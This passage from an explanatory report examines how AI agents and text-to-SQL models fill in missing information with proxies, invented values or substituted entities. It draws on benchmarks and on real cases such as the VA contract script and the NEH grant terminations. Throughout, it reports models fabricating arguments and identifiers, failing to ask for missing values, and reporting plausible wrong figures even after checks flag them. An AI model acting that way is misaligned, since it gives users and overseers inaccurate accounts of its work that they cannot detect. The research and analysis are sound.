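Some definitions are still better than others. *The Measurement Revolution?* argues that no single requirement can establish that a measure captures a concept, but that each added requirement narrows the set of plausible measures. Counting a loan's principal twice fails any reasonable requirement, and so does treating one overdrawn afternoon as a sustained problem. The comparative class is the most debatable. Excluding all of it would leave about 110 failures, or 47% of the requests.

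### Newer models

GPT-4o is an old model, and Mahmud and Kandogan leave open whether other models fail in the same ways. Lin and colleagues tested sixteen models on 1,800 questions and a deliberately defective version of each. Some defective versions use a concept that matches nothing in the schema, and others need a field that the schema lacks. When the prompt simply asked for SQL, the models noticed 32% of the defects on average. Newer models did better. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed 28% and Claude Opus 5.5 noticed 49%, the highest rate of any model, while OpenAI's models improved from 26% for GPT-5.4 to 42% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

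Lin and colleagues also had two judge models label 8,000 failures. In 73% of them, both judges found that the model had introduced an unsupported interpretation, value or proxy. With the plain prompt, the figure was 81%. This category combines proxies with other assumptions, so there is no separate rate for proxies, but the results show that when models make a defective question answerable, they usually do so by inventing a missing piece.

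Warning the models in the prompt that the question might contain errors helped considerably. They then noticed 76% of the concepts that matched nothing in the schema, but only 59% of the missing tables and fields, possibly because a schema with one field missing still contains related fields that are easy to substitute. The warning also reduced the share of questions without errors for which the models wrote SQL, from 99% to 90%.

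Sullutrone and colleagues provide evidence closer to the policy class. Some of their unanswerable questions depend on a fact or rule that is in neither the database nor the accompanying notes. They gave these questions to nine open models and Claude Haiku 5.5. When a model answered with SQL anyway, 64% of its queries on average contained a number that appeared in neither the question nor the notes. One query used a reputation score of at least 1,000 as the criterion for a "gold badge". Of these SQL answers, 78% returned rows, so the user would have seen an ordinary-looking result.

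Sometimes the database recorded two kinds of thing but not the requested link between them. When the same models wrote SQL anyway, they mostly joined the two through some other connection. In the paper's university database, a request for each student's supervisor could therefore return the teachers in the student's department.

Asking a second model may not catch such substitutions. Sullutrone and colleagues found that models share their defaults on ambiguous questions. Where at least five models leaned towards one of two readings, an average of 94% of those models leaned the same way, compared with 64% if each had chosen at random. If models choose proxies in a similar way, two of them could agree on *median_income* and both be wrong.

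*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. It introduced the Data Agent Benchmark, whose questions require an agent to combine several databases with inconsistent identifiers and facts buried in free text. In the first edition, five models attempted each of 54 questions 50 times. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, got 38% right. GPT-5 then classified 1,147 of the wrong answers. In 45% the agent had a correct plan and the right data but computed the answer incorrectly, in 40% the plan was wrong, and in only 15% the agent had used the wrong data. A later edition has 104 questions and newer models, the best of which scored 57%. Bad plans and faulty computation caused 90% of the errors in that edition.

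So agents usually find the right field when there is one. The benchmark doesn't test what they do when there isn't, because it includes only questions with a single definite answer in the data and excludes open-ended ones like "why are my sales going down?" The 15% therefore covers cases where an agent overlooked a field, which the lender's agent did not do.

Even in this benchmark, some "wrong plans" look more like disputed definitions. One question asks which decade of publication has the highest average book rating. An agent averaged each book's ratings and then averaged those results within each decade. The benchmark marks this as an error because its reference answer averages all the individual ratings in a decade. Xu and colleagues treat the same kind of choice as open in their film example.

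### "Downtown" Seattle

In 2025 several news outlets reported that violent crime in downtown Seattle was 36% lower in June through August than in the same months of 2024. In *Thucy*, Theologitis and Suciu (2026) gave this claim to an agent system that checks public statements against databases. The lead agent ran on GPT-5, and the database held about 1.5 million crime records from the Seattle police.

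No field in the police data records whether a crime took place "downtown". The agent used the neighbourhood field and counted Belltown, Downtown Commercial and Pioneer Square, then tried again with Chinatown included. It found either a modest rise or a slight fall, and judged the claim inaccurate. Its report listed the neighbourhoods under "Assumptions and notes".

Theologitis and Suciu at first thought this reasonable and said a human analyst would have done the same. To see whether another boundary would reproduce the 36%, they edited the agent's SQL to count crimes by distance from the central library. Violent crime had risen by 23% within 0.5 km, but had fallen by 22% within 0.7 km and by 4% within 1.5 km.

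The claim was eventually traced to the Downtown Seattle Association, which had written about the police's "M sectors". Given that wording, the agent used the sector field, which had been in the database all along. It counted 105 crimes in the summer of 2024 and 67 in the summer of 2025, and declared the claim verified.

Theologitis and Suciu also found that about half the values in the neighbourhood field were missing. A filter on neighbourhood names drops every row where the name is blank, and SQL gives no warning. The researchers do not work out how much of the discrepancy came from the blanks and how much from the different boundary. If the blanks were spread evenly over places and years, they would barely affect the percentage change, and most of the discrepancy would come from the different boundary.

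The agent in this case named its definition, as critics of silent proxies ask, and also tested a second one. A reader of its report could therefore have objected to the choice of neighbourhoods. But the agent overlooked the missing values, so it did not mention them in its notes. Theologitis and Suciu spotted the gap immediately, but only because the system also returns its SQL. A reader who doesn't know SQL would have had to rely on the notes.

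### Whether a vague request excuses the proxy

The fault in many of these cases arguably lies with the request. If someone asks for "risky" customers or crime "downtown" without defining the term, a human analyst would also have to choose what it means. Theologitis and Suciu's first reaction to the neighbourhood field supports this. Mahmud and Kandogan also cite Gomm and colleagues' distinction between queries that context or a conversation can resolve and queries that are simply underspecified.

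The defence works best for comparative terms and words like "demanding", but it does not cover the whole study. "Total amount paid back" is not vague. "Reportable" is defined exactly in a rulebook that the agent has not seen, so the sensible response is to ask for the rulebook. "Sustained" does not specify a length of time, but it cannot mean a single moment.

When a request is vague, an analyst can write, "I took 'risky' to mean two missed payments in a year." This takes almost no effort and lets the manager object. Current models could do the same more often than they do. Xu and colleagues gave four recent models 204 requests that left a calculation open to interpretation, and explicitly asked them to state any important assumption and supply SQL for other readings. Depending on the model, only 38% to 70% of responses mentioned that there was a choice. In cases where a model could compute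 both readings when asked for each separately, it returned both for the vague request 15% to 58% of the time.

The models rarely added needless caveats. When the wording settled the choice, each model wrongly called it open in at most one of 204 responses. These tests are an imperfect comparison for missing concepts, because their data supported both readings. The lender's agent has no second figure to offer and could only disclose the substitution.

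Some developers do not rely on the model to report that the database lacks a concept. *Never the Number* (2026) describes a team that trained its own text-to-SQL model on tens of thousands of question-and-query pairs from an existing rule-based system. The team kept the rules as the core of its product, partly because users cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one when the query is fluent, the column looks plausible and the number is about the right size. It also doubted that a language model's own confidence could serve as a warning.

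## Missing arguments and substituted entities in tool calls

Many tools do one fixed job, such as booking a flight or checking a loan application. An agent using one fills in the tool's fields instead of writing SQL. It has the same problem as the lender's agent when nobody has given it the information for a required field, or when the records do not contain the company the user named.

### One call, step by step

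Suppose the lender adds a tool that calculates how much credit a customer can afford. A simplified definition looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "assess_affordability",
  "description": "Returns the highest limit a customer can afford.",
  "fields": {
    "customer_id": "text",
    "annual_income": "number",
    "monthly_rent": "number"
  },
  "required": ["customer_id", "annual_income"]
}
```

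The manager asks, "Can customer C1047 afford a limit of £6,000?" The agent copies the customer's number from the question and leaves out the rent, which is optional. It can't leave out the income, because the program rejects any call that lacks a required field. So it looks up the median for the customer's postcode and sends this:

```json
{
  "name": "assess_affordability",
  "arguments": {"customer_id": "C1047", "annual_income": 58200}
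}
```

The program confirms that both required fields are there and that the income is a number. It returns a maximum limit of £7,300, and the agent tells the manager "yes".

The program checked only the form of the call, which would be the same whether 58,200 came from a payslip or the agent made it up. The postcode median would still pass if the lender added a rule against negative incomes or incomes above a million. An empty optional field can also distort the assessment, since a program that treats missing rent as zero would assess C1047 as someone who lives rent-free.

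Agents also invent identifiers. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a factory agent that had to report defects at the bonding station. The agent searched for "BOND-1", a plausible name, but the factory called the station "S4". The query returned no rows, and the agent reported excellent quality at the station that had the line's highest defect rate that week. In a test of 72 tool calls, the model invented 43% of the identifiers. When Chethan restricted the field to identifiers from the factory's own list, the model invented none. The lender could not use this fix for incomes, because it has no list of correct values like the factory's complete list of stations.

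Some evaluators check where each argument came from. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, counts a value as fabricated if it has no source in the user's words, an earlier tool result, a policy or simple arithmetic. It treats fabrication as worse when the tool changes records than when it only reads them. *UniACE* (2026) fails an agent for any invented argument but accepts a value the agent correctly inferred from context. Rules like these catch an income with no source, but EVA-Bench's rule could miss the postcode median because an earlier tool call returned it.

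### A study of 900 traces

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 traces by hand to find out how agents fail. The traces came from three open models: IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model attempted ten tasks 30 times each, with names and data that changed between attempts. The tasks involved creating files, extracting lines of text, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. Each agent had 29 tools and at most 20 steps.

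Roig started without categories and derived four from recurring patterns. Agents acted before checking, for instance by guessing table names. They replaced missing entities with similar ones. Irrelevant tables and files distracted them. When they handled large blocks of data or repeated errors, they sent malformed calls or got stuck in loops.

Several of the database failures resemble proxies. One task asked for the number of orders above a figure such as 24,734. Granite and Maverick sometimes compared the figure with the order's ID number, `ORD_ID`, instead of its amount, `ORD_AMT`. Roig suspects the models had rarely seen sums of money that weren't round numbers in example queries. The right field was available, so this was a mistake rather than a proxy. In another task, Granite had to count large orders from one region. In some attempts it found the right table but, instead of looking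 up the column names, dropped the region filter and counted orders from all regions.

The cases closest to a proxy involved companies missing from the database. DeepSeek and Maverick searched for the company in the question, found that it was absent, and then reported figures for a company with a similar name. DeepSeek sometimes removed the company condition and used every company's orders. It often acknowledged the substitution in its reasoning, but the required output was a file of figures, which has no obvious place for such a note.

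Roig counted 0 as the correct answer for a missing company, but the task did not tell agents this. A user might prefer "no such company", since 0 could also describe a real customer that had ordered nothing. In an easier version that told agents to read the schema first and to answer 0 if the company was missing, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 52.9% to 87.5%. Some of the original failures may therefore reflect the unstated convention, although giving another company's figures would be wrong under any convention.

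The instruction to read the schema had an even larger effect on Granite. With the instruction, it succeeded in 13 of 30 attempts at the regional task and in 30 of 30 at an easier version. Before, it had queried a table called `orders` when the real one was `enterprise_orders`. The instruction fixes this kind of failure, where the data exist but the agent has not checked the schema. The lender's agent, by contrast, had already read the schema, which is how it found *median_income*.

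An agent can also misread a schema it has seen. Granite confused an order's ID with its amount even after inspecting the tables. DeepSeek failed 10 of 30 attempts at a task that included irrelevant tables because it multiplied each order's amount by a product's base price, even though the amount was already the revenue.

Roig does not count how often the models replaced a missing company, so the study shows that this happens but not how common it is. The models are now old and ran without extended reasoning. Roig had also tried using language models to analyse the traces, but abandoned this because their findings, though plausible, often did not hold up when checked.

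### Benchmarks that withhold a value

Other studies create the problem deliberately by removing one piece of information from a request. In *RealControlBench* (2026), the agent should call the tool if it has the right tool and every required argument, ask the user if an argument is missing, and abstain if no tool fits.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in an older benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench, made up arguments instead of asking for them. In another, ToolBeHonest, leading models scored only 37% to 45% at recognising tasks that their tools could not solve. *AgentAbstain*'s own benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks, each with a complete version and a version with a single defect. On average, 17 models handled 80.6% of the complete versions correctly but abstained on only 59.1% of the defective ones. When the defect was a missing parameter, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best,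 handling both versions correctly in 69.4% of pairs, compared with 60.5% for GPT-5.5 and 55.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which developers often cite when they release a model, also includes tasks with missing values or tools. But *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that BFCL does not score the turn on which the model should ask for what is missing. In one item, the user wants to buy shares but does not name the company. The scorer skips that turn whether the model asks for the name or guesses and places an order, and the user's next scripted message supplies the name. BFCL's developers once added a check for such turns but removed it eight days later.

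A model can therefore score well without asking questions. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a call with a placeholder such as "my_token" can still pass. In conversations with a missing value, xLAM-2-70b, an open model specialized for tool calls, asked a question in 8.5% and passed 74.5%. GPT-5 asked in 97.5% and passed 41.0%.

Liu and Han scored the neglected turn themselves. They used 223 pairs, each with a complete request and the same request with something missing, and checked whether the model tried to change anything, such as by placing an order. GPT-5.4 had the best overall result of the seven models. It acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, while the other models held back on 52.0% to 66.8%. BFCL's official score on the same incomplete items ranked GPT-5.4 sixth.

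They left out another 134 pairs, nearly all of which withheld a value needed only for a lookup. On those pairs, the test could not distinguish a model that looks up what it can and then asks from one that looks up a guessed value. The lender's original query was a lookup, so we can infer little about it from the 78.0%. However, about half of the tasks in *AgentAbstain* only ask for information, and models were barely better at holding back on them (61.8%) than on tasks that would change something (58.5%).

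Newer models still ask few clarifying questions on information tasks. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often leave requirements unsaid. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Some cases needed no question, so these rates do not measure success. Across the whole benchmark, the models asked 609 questions, of which only 24% concerned something the user had omitted and 53% concerned something already stated.

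In most of these tests, the user is assumed to know the missing value. BFCL's script supplies it on the next turn. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) grades clarification on a five-point scale and gives full marks only if the agent obtains the values from the user and then uses them correctly. But the lender's manager does not know what C1047 earns. Asking would at least reveal that the figure is missing, but the manager mainly needs to hear that the lender has no income figure for this customer. *AgentAbstain* would accept that answer, because it counts an explicit refusal as well as a question.

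### When the API ignores the filter

Sometimes the agent instead requests the right thing but receives the answer to a different question. Suppose the lender's agent gets its data through an API, an interface through which one program requests data from another. It asks how many customers have a limit below £5,000 and a postcode median above £50,000, but gets the name of the second filter slightly wrong. A strict API would return an error, but a lenient one ignores the unknown filter, returns the standard success code, 200, and counts everyone with a low limit. The agent then reports 3,000 customers instead of 412.

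*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tests how 15 public research APIs respond to plausible mistakes. Ten ignored a misnamed filter. One of them, the chemistry database ChEMBL, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. When other faults are included, such as ignoring a filter whose value contained a typo, 11 of the 15 APIs failed silently.

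Their system, SilentGuard, sits in the program that runs the agent's tool calls. It checks a count by sending extra queries to the same API. Let *F* be a filter made of several conditions, *C* the last of them, and *G* the filter without *C*. If *N* is the number of matching records, then

*N*(*F*) + *N*(*G* and not *C*) = *N*(*G*)

In the lender's case, the number of low-limit customers in richer postcodes plus the number in other postcodes must equal the total number of low-limit customers. With a working filter, 412 + 2,588 = 3,000. If the API ignores the filter, all three queries return 3,000, and the two parts add up to 6,000 instead. SilentGuard repeats the test for every condition. If a count fails, it resends the request, and if the count fails again, it withholds the number from the agent.

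On tasks with deliberately planted faults, seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs without protection and 1.7% with SilentGuard. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong counts fell from 89.4% to zero. But SilentGuard rarely recovers the right number. With the open models, 95.8% of protected runs ended with no count, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. On real APIs whose documentation misnamed a filter, the simpler check of comparing the request with the API's published list of parameters worked just as well as the full SilentGuard system. It cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%, compared with 21.3% for the full system.

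The count identity assumes that every record either meets a condition or does not, so a customer with no recorded postcode could make the sum wrong. It also misses faults that keep the sums consistent. On six fault types that Dip and colleagues wrote after fixing the design, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. The identity also cannot test a filter that the agent never sent, such as the region that Granite dropped.

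Nor would it detect the postcode proxy, because the counts add up whatever *median_income* measures.

### Why agents proceed instead of asking

These failures are partly due to missing context. Chethan's agent lacked the factory's station names, and Granite had not read the schema. Both improved when someone supplied the information or told the agent where to look. But agents also continue after the problem is visible. In the *AgentAbstain* tasks where a problem emerged partway through, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had revealed it. Dip and colleagues had a second model judge each count using the results of the consistency check. When it flagged a count as suspect, the agents still reported that count in 77.4% of runs.

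Those agents seem to have assumed they had to give a number. A warning from the check barely helped, and 70.1% of answers were still wrong. An instruction allowing the answer "cannot be determined" changed almost nothing without the check, but adding it to the warning reduced the share of wrong answers to 18.2%, with a range of zero to 59% depending on the model.

Sometimes a model must supply a value. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models how people had reacted to a social media post. The input gave the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, so no model could know the reaction. Usman changed only the format of the answer. GPT-5.5 described a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 trials when it had to choose from a fixed set of options in a required field. When the options included "insufficient evidence", it never invented a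 reaction.

A second test used support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's mood every time. It inferred "frustrated" from the ticket's high priority and the customer's three earlier contacts, so those fields were proxies in the strict sense. When the form asked for a quotation, the model wrote that none was available, because the text field allowed that answer.

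An "insufficient evidence" option did not help every model. All nine smaller open models still invented reactions in at least 60% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. Most of these models had also invented reactions in prose, where they could say they did not know. The required format cannot explain that, and training seems the most likely cause. Model size does not explain the results well, because in the required format Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every time while the larger Sonnet usually complied. But Sonnet refused every time on the support tickets, so whatever it had learned did not carry over from one subject to the other.

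Several researchers suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks. BFCL shows how this could happen. Liu and Han told GPT-5.4 to carry on with the task without asking questions or refusing. When a request lacked a value, the model acted anyway on 22.8% of turns, up from 11.4%. Its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category. In about 55% of the newly passed conversations, the model had previously received its answer and then stopped too early, so not all of the gain rewarded recklessness. Still, a developer who tuned a model to this score would have no reason to teach it to ask for missing values.

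That evidence is about the score, and nobody has shown that a developer trained on it. Zhao and colleagues found that models specialised for tool calls seldom ask, but could not identify which stage of training was responsible. Roig attributes agents' replacement of missing companies to tuning for helpfulness, but concedes that this is impossible to confirm because developers keep their training secret. Training can also have the opposite effect. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 92.2% on Roig's full benchmark, while its predecessor V3, which has the same architecture, scored 59.4%. Roig attributes the difference to further training that taught V3.1 to check its assumptions and recover from errors.

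Of these explanations, the form has the strongest evidence because Usman changed nothing else. It applies directly to *assess_affordability*, which requires an income and accepts only a number. It cannot explain why the lender's first agent didn't write "we hold no incomes" in its answer, which it was free to do.

Buyers may add to the pressure if they choose models by counting crashes. When Haiku refused to fill in the form, it replied in prose, which most software would treat as a crash. GPT-5.5, which invented the answers, returned a valid form every time, so these buyers would choose it over Haiku.

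## Reported cases from systems in use

Researchers who remove a value from a request know what is missing and can check how the agent responded. When an agent works for a company or a government office, usually nobody is running that check, and the public learns of failures from engineers' write-ups, leaks and lawsuits. Five questions help to decide whether a reported case involves a harmful proxy that an agent chose and did not disclose:

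1. Did the system lack the information it needed?
2. Did the system choose the substitute, or did a person?
3. Did the user know about the substitution?
4. What happened as a result?
5. How good is the source?

### Failures that engineers found in their own systems

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that Wu built and operates. About 40 scheduled jobs collect notes, news and papers, and language models turn this material into digests for one user. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated check passed.

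Wu calls four of the 22 "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turned an internal error into fluent, false output. One began in a nightly job that looks for common themes in about 290 notes. A malformed character cut a request short, so the server returned an error. The script then saved the error messages in place of extracts from the notes. A model looking for themes in this file wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models), and the user received it as a routine digest. The most important fix was a single operator that kept error messages out of the data.

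The notes were missing in this incident, but the script had put the error messages in their place before the model received any input. The messages also contained no information about the notes, whereas a postcode median is at least weak evidence of a customer's income. In another incident, the model itself inferred from a list of research papers, supplied as background, that the user's own project must have been released. It then announced a version number that existed only in the project's internal records. This resembles the use of a proxy because the model treated real data about one thing as evidence of another, but nobody had asked whether the project had been released.

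The remaining two cases are less similar to the lender's. In one, an old system alert left in a conversation led the model to tell the user to change a security setting. In the other, a weekly review job failed, and an ordinary script with no model in it presented some leftover headings as the review.

Wu published all 22 incident reports, so others can examine them. Wu and Claude wrote the reports and classified the incidents, but no independent reader checked the classification. Claude had also helped build the system, and it drafted the paper.

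Romitelli (2026), in *When an Agent Tool Call Becomes a Real Request*, describes a date filter that failed in his own system. A recruiter asked an assistant for candidates published since a certain date. The model wrote a sensible filter, such as `date_published gt 2026-01-14T00:00:00Z`, where `gt` means "greater than". Romitelli's program, which he calls the bridge, had to translate this for the application that ran the search, but it recognised a date only after `ge`, "greater than or equal to". It therefore left the date field empty and sent the search anyway, along with the original filter text, which the application could not read. The assistant reported a plausible count that included candidates from every period.

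This case resembles the APIs that ignored misnamed filters in the tests by Dip and colleagues. The agent did not choose a proxy, since the database held the dates and the model had requested them. The same bridge also had a tool called `get_recent_candidates` that never sent a date. A programmer had knowingly used an undated search in place of a search for recent candidates, with a comment in the code that someone would need to add date filtering. The tool's name hid the difference from both the model and the recruiter.

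Romitelli's account is more useful than most vendor anecdotes because he shows the faulty request and is describing his own mistake, though he does not report how many searches went wrong or whether any candidate lost a job as a result. A company that sells semantic layers (maintained definitions of how to compute business terms from a database's fields) benefits from a story about an agent that misreported revenue because it lacked a semantic layer. If the story names no customer and shows no query, a reader cannot tell whether the field was missing, the agent overlooked it, or the event happened at all.

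### Veterans' contracts judged by their opening pages

In February 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers, had tens of thousands of contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at Trump's cost-cutting body, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a script to sort them and finished the first version on his second day. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the flagged contracts from a source. It reported in June 2025 that the script had marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation.

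The script sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, to an OpenAI model. One request extracted details such as the contract's total value, and a second asked whether the contract was "munchable". Lavingia had thus used the opening pages as a proxy for the whole document. He said he had to use an older model that the VA had under contract. He also chose the main test, whether a contract directly supported patient care, which is a poor proxy for what a hospital system needs. The model flagged several contracts for internet service on the grounds that it supports patient care only indirectly, which is true, but hospitals still need it.

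ProPublica's separate analysis of the prompts found no definition of "core medical/benefits" or of a necessary consultant, and no information about reasonable prices, so the model had to fill in these gaps. For one contract, the model wrote "not found" in every field. *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, ProPublica's work reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, shows that the first prompt had told it to write this when it could not find something. In the second step, the model still classed the contract as munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was actually for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

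Of these cases, this one is the closest to the lender's agent, because the model lacked the information and still gave a definite answer. It differs in that the model filled the gap with its own assumption instead of a recorded field, and stated that assumption in its written justification. ProPublica does not say whether the VA cancelled the contract.

The script also listed about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica calls these values hallucinated, but it also found that the model sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page or read an outdated version of the contract. Such misreadings hardly explain why so many contracts received the same value. The correct values were available in USASpending, a public database. Waldo Jaquith, who once oversaw technology contracts at the US Treasury, said DOGE was looking "where it's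 easy to get, rather than where it's correct".

ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA later cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in developing cancer treatments. The script did not necessarily cause these cancellations. Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before the VA ended it, and that VA staff corrected the wrong values. The VA also described several rounds of review. Employees told ProPublica that earlier in the year they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each defence to 255 characters. These limits predate Lavingia's script, so they are evidence that the department's reviews could be hurried, but not of how staff treated his list.

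### Humanities grants and an undefined question

The records are much better for the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In April 2025 more than 1,400 of its grants lost their funding. Scholars and their associations sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) found that two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had made the decisions.

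Before a model was involved, NEH staff rated each grant by its connection to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and related subjects that the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and kept a list headed "Craziest Grants". He then turned to grants the staff had marked not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin its answer with yes or no and stay within 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

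ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of inscribed Roman laws because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also answered yes for a whaling museum that had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC* that a heating and air-conditioning project also received the label.

Fox chose both the short descriptions and the criterion, which included the words "at all" and so could cover almost anything about culture or history. His keyword list suggests that he would have used crude proxies even without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT decided what DEI meant for each grant, and often treated a general word in the description as enough evidence. The court thought ChatGPT might also have inferred that the user wanted reasons to cancel grants, which is plausible but untested. Running the same descriptions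 with a definition of DEI and a more neutral question would give some idea of how many errors came from the prompt.

The government argued that ChatGPT had caused any viewpoint discrimination. The court rejected this because DOGE's employees had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. It found no example of Fox disagreeing with ChatGPT's rationale and sparing the grant. The ruling settles who was legally responsible, at least for now, but a person can be fully responsible for a classification that a model largely made.

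Who counts as the user also matters here. Fox knew that ChatGPT had written the rationales. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, whose name appeared on the termination letters, did not know that anyone had used it. But he could read the rationales, and that was enough for him to object. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that grants whose rationale showed no connection to DEI should keep their funding. He had no power to act on this objection, and Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him.

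The court counted 1,057 grants that DOGE identified as DEI in this way and cancelled for that reason alone. Better labels might not have saved many of them, because DOGE kept only about 40 grants from the Biden years, and McDonald testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate". In May 2026 the court held that the terminations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them, and ordered the government to rescind them. The government appealed in July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

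### How close the cases come

| | Needed information missing? | Who chose the substitute? | Did the user know? | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False platform crisis** (Wu) | Yes, after an error | A faulty script; the model then interpreted the error messages | No | One false digest | The system's builder, with public incident reports |
| **Recruiting assistant** (Romitelli) | No | The bridge code | No | Wrong counts; no known effect on candidates | The system's builder, with the faulty request |
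| **VA contracts** (ProPublica) | Missing from the opening pages, often present elsewhere | Lavingia chose the pages and the test; the model filled the gaps | Lavingia knew about the pages; the model stated at least one assumption | At least two dozen flagged contracts cancelled, cause uncertain | Leaked code and results, interviews |
| **NEH grants** (court ruling) | Missing from the short descriptions | Fox chose the descriptions and the question; ChatGPT interpreted "DEI" | Fox did, McDonald did not | 1,057 grants cancelled as DEI | Sworn testimony, the exact prompt, spreadsheets |

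None of the four cases is a clear example of an agent that chose a proxy, concealed it and caused harm. The two with serious consequences did not involve agents in the full sense. Lavingia's script made fixed requests, and ChatGPT received one description at a time, so neither model could look for better data. An agent with suitable tools could have opened the rest of a contract or looked up its value in USASpending. It would also have had many more fields to choose a proxy from.

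The health-cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied affected patients on a large scale, but its developers had chosen cost as the target. Documented harm from proxies in general is therefore easier to find than harm from proxies that a model chose.

### Why such cases are hard to see

Romitelli expects someone to report a wrongly sorted list within a day, because the right rows appear in an obviously odd order. When the date filter fails, the query returns different rows but a plausible count, so users have no reason to complain and the error goes unreported.

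Wu estimates that a person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, some after a few hours and others after weeks. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but Wu points out that the study excludes any failure those tests caught early. The study also excludes failures that nobody has noticed yet. Wu's user could spot errors more easily than most, because someone who reads that their own project has been released knows whether it has. The lender's manager, by contrast, does not know what 412 strangers earn. The customers are no more likely to notice, because a person missing from the list never applied for anything and receives no refusal to question.

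Logs may not help if they record the wrong events. Romitelli's bridge logged a line whenever it extracted a date but nothing when it failed. His system also discarded errors from its secondary agents, so an agent that crashed every time looked the same as one with nothing to add. Crashes could even shorten response times, because a crashed agent stops early. In Wu's longest incident, which lasted 60 days, the tools used to diagnose a missing-data problem were missing data themselves. The operating system blocked them from looking at a disk, and the system recorded their empty results as normal.

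Outsiders also need to see the system's inputs, not just its results. The reporters on the VA story had both, so they could compare the instructions with the mistakes, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. In the NEH case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or the keyword searches. Those came out only after the court ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. The ACLS, an association of scholarly societies that was among the plaintiffs, has since published exhibits and videos of testimony. A bank or insurer that discovers a similar mistake may be able to correct it without making such records public. Two of the four cases come from government, but this may reflect who had to release records more than where proxies do the most damage.

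ProPublica later reported that Democrats on a Senate committee had counted 655 cancelled VA contracts, dozens more than the department's own lists showed, and that those lists also contained significant errors. Without a reliable list of cancelled contracts, nobody can work out how often human reviewers failed to catch the script's mistakes. ProPublica also reported that two senators had asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and the use of AI.

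FedScoop reported that the same inspector general found, in a separate study, that the VA had given clinical staff general-purpose AI chat tools without proper oversight, which limited its ability to monitor errors. The finding does not show that any of these tools used a proxy, but a hospital that does not track wrong answers is unlikely to discover which ones came from a substituted field.

Incident databases can only partly make up for this, because they often depend on press reports. A report on the VA script in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, repeats ProPublica's findings and dates Lavingia's arrival at DOGE to March 2023, almost two years before DOGE existed. Several pages about the script might look like independent confirmation when they all rest on the same leak. The databases' categories can also make proxies hard to find. For example, the wrong contract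 values might be filed under "hallucination", and someone searching for substituted fields would probably skip them.

For these reasons, the lack of a clear public case is weak evidence that harmful agent-chosen proxies are rare, especially since models readily substitute fields and values in laboratory tests. But it is not evidence that they are common, and some organisations may catch the errors before acting on them, as Lavingia said VA staff did with the contract values.

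## Proxy discrimination in fair-lending law

The manager wanted to know only about income, but if the agent's list leaves out most of one racial group, the lender may have a legal problem as well as a bad list. Although the lender deals in pounds and postcodes, the example from here on assumes that it lends in the United States, where the federal rules on proxies in lending changed in 2026.

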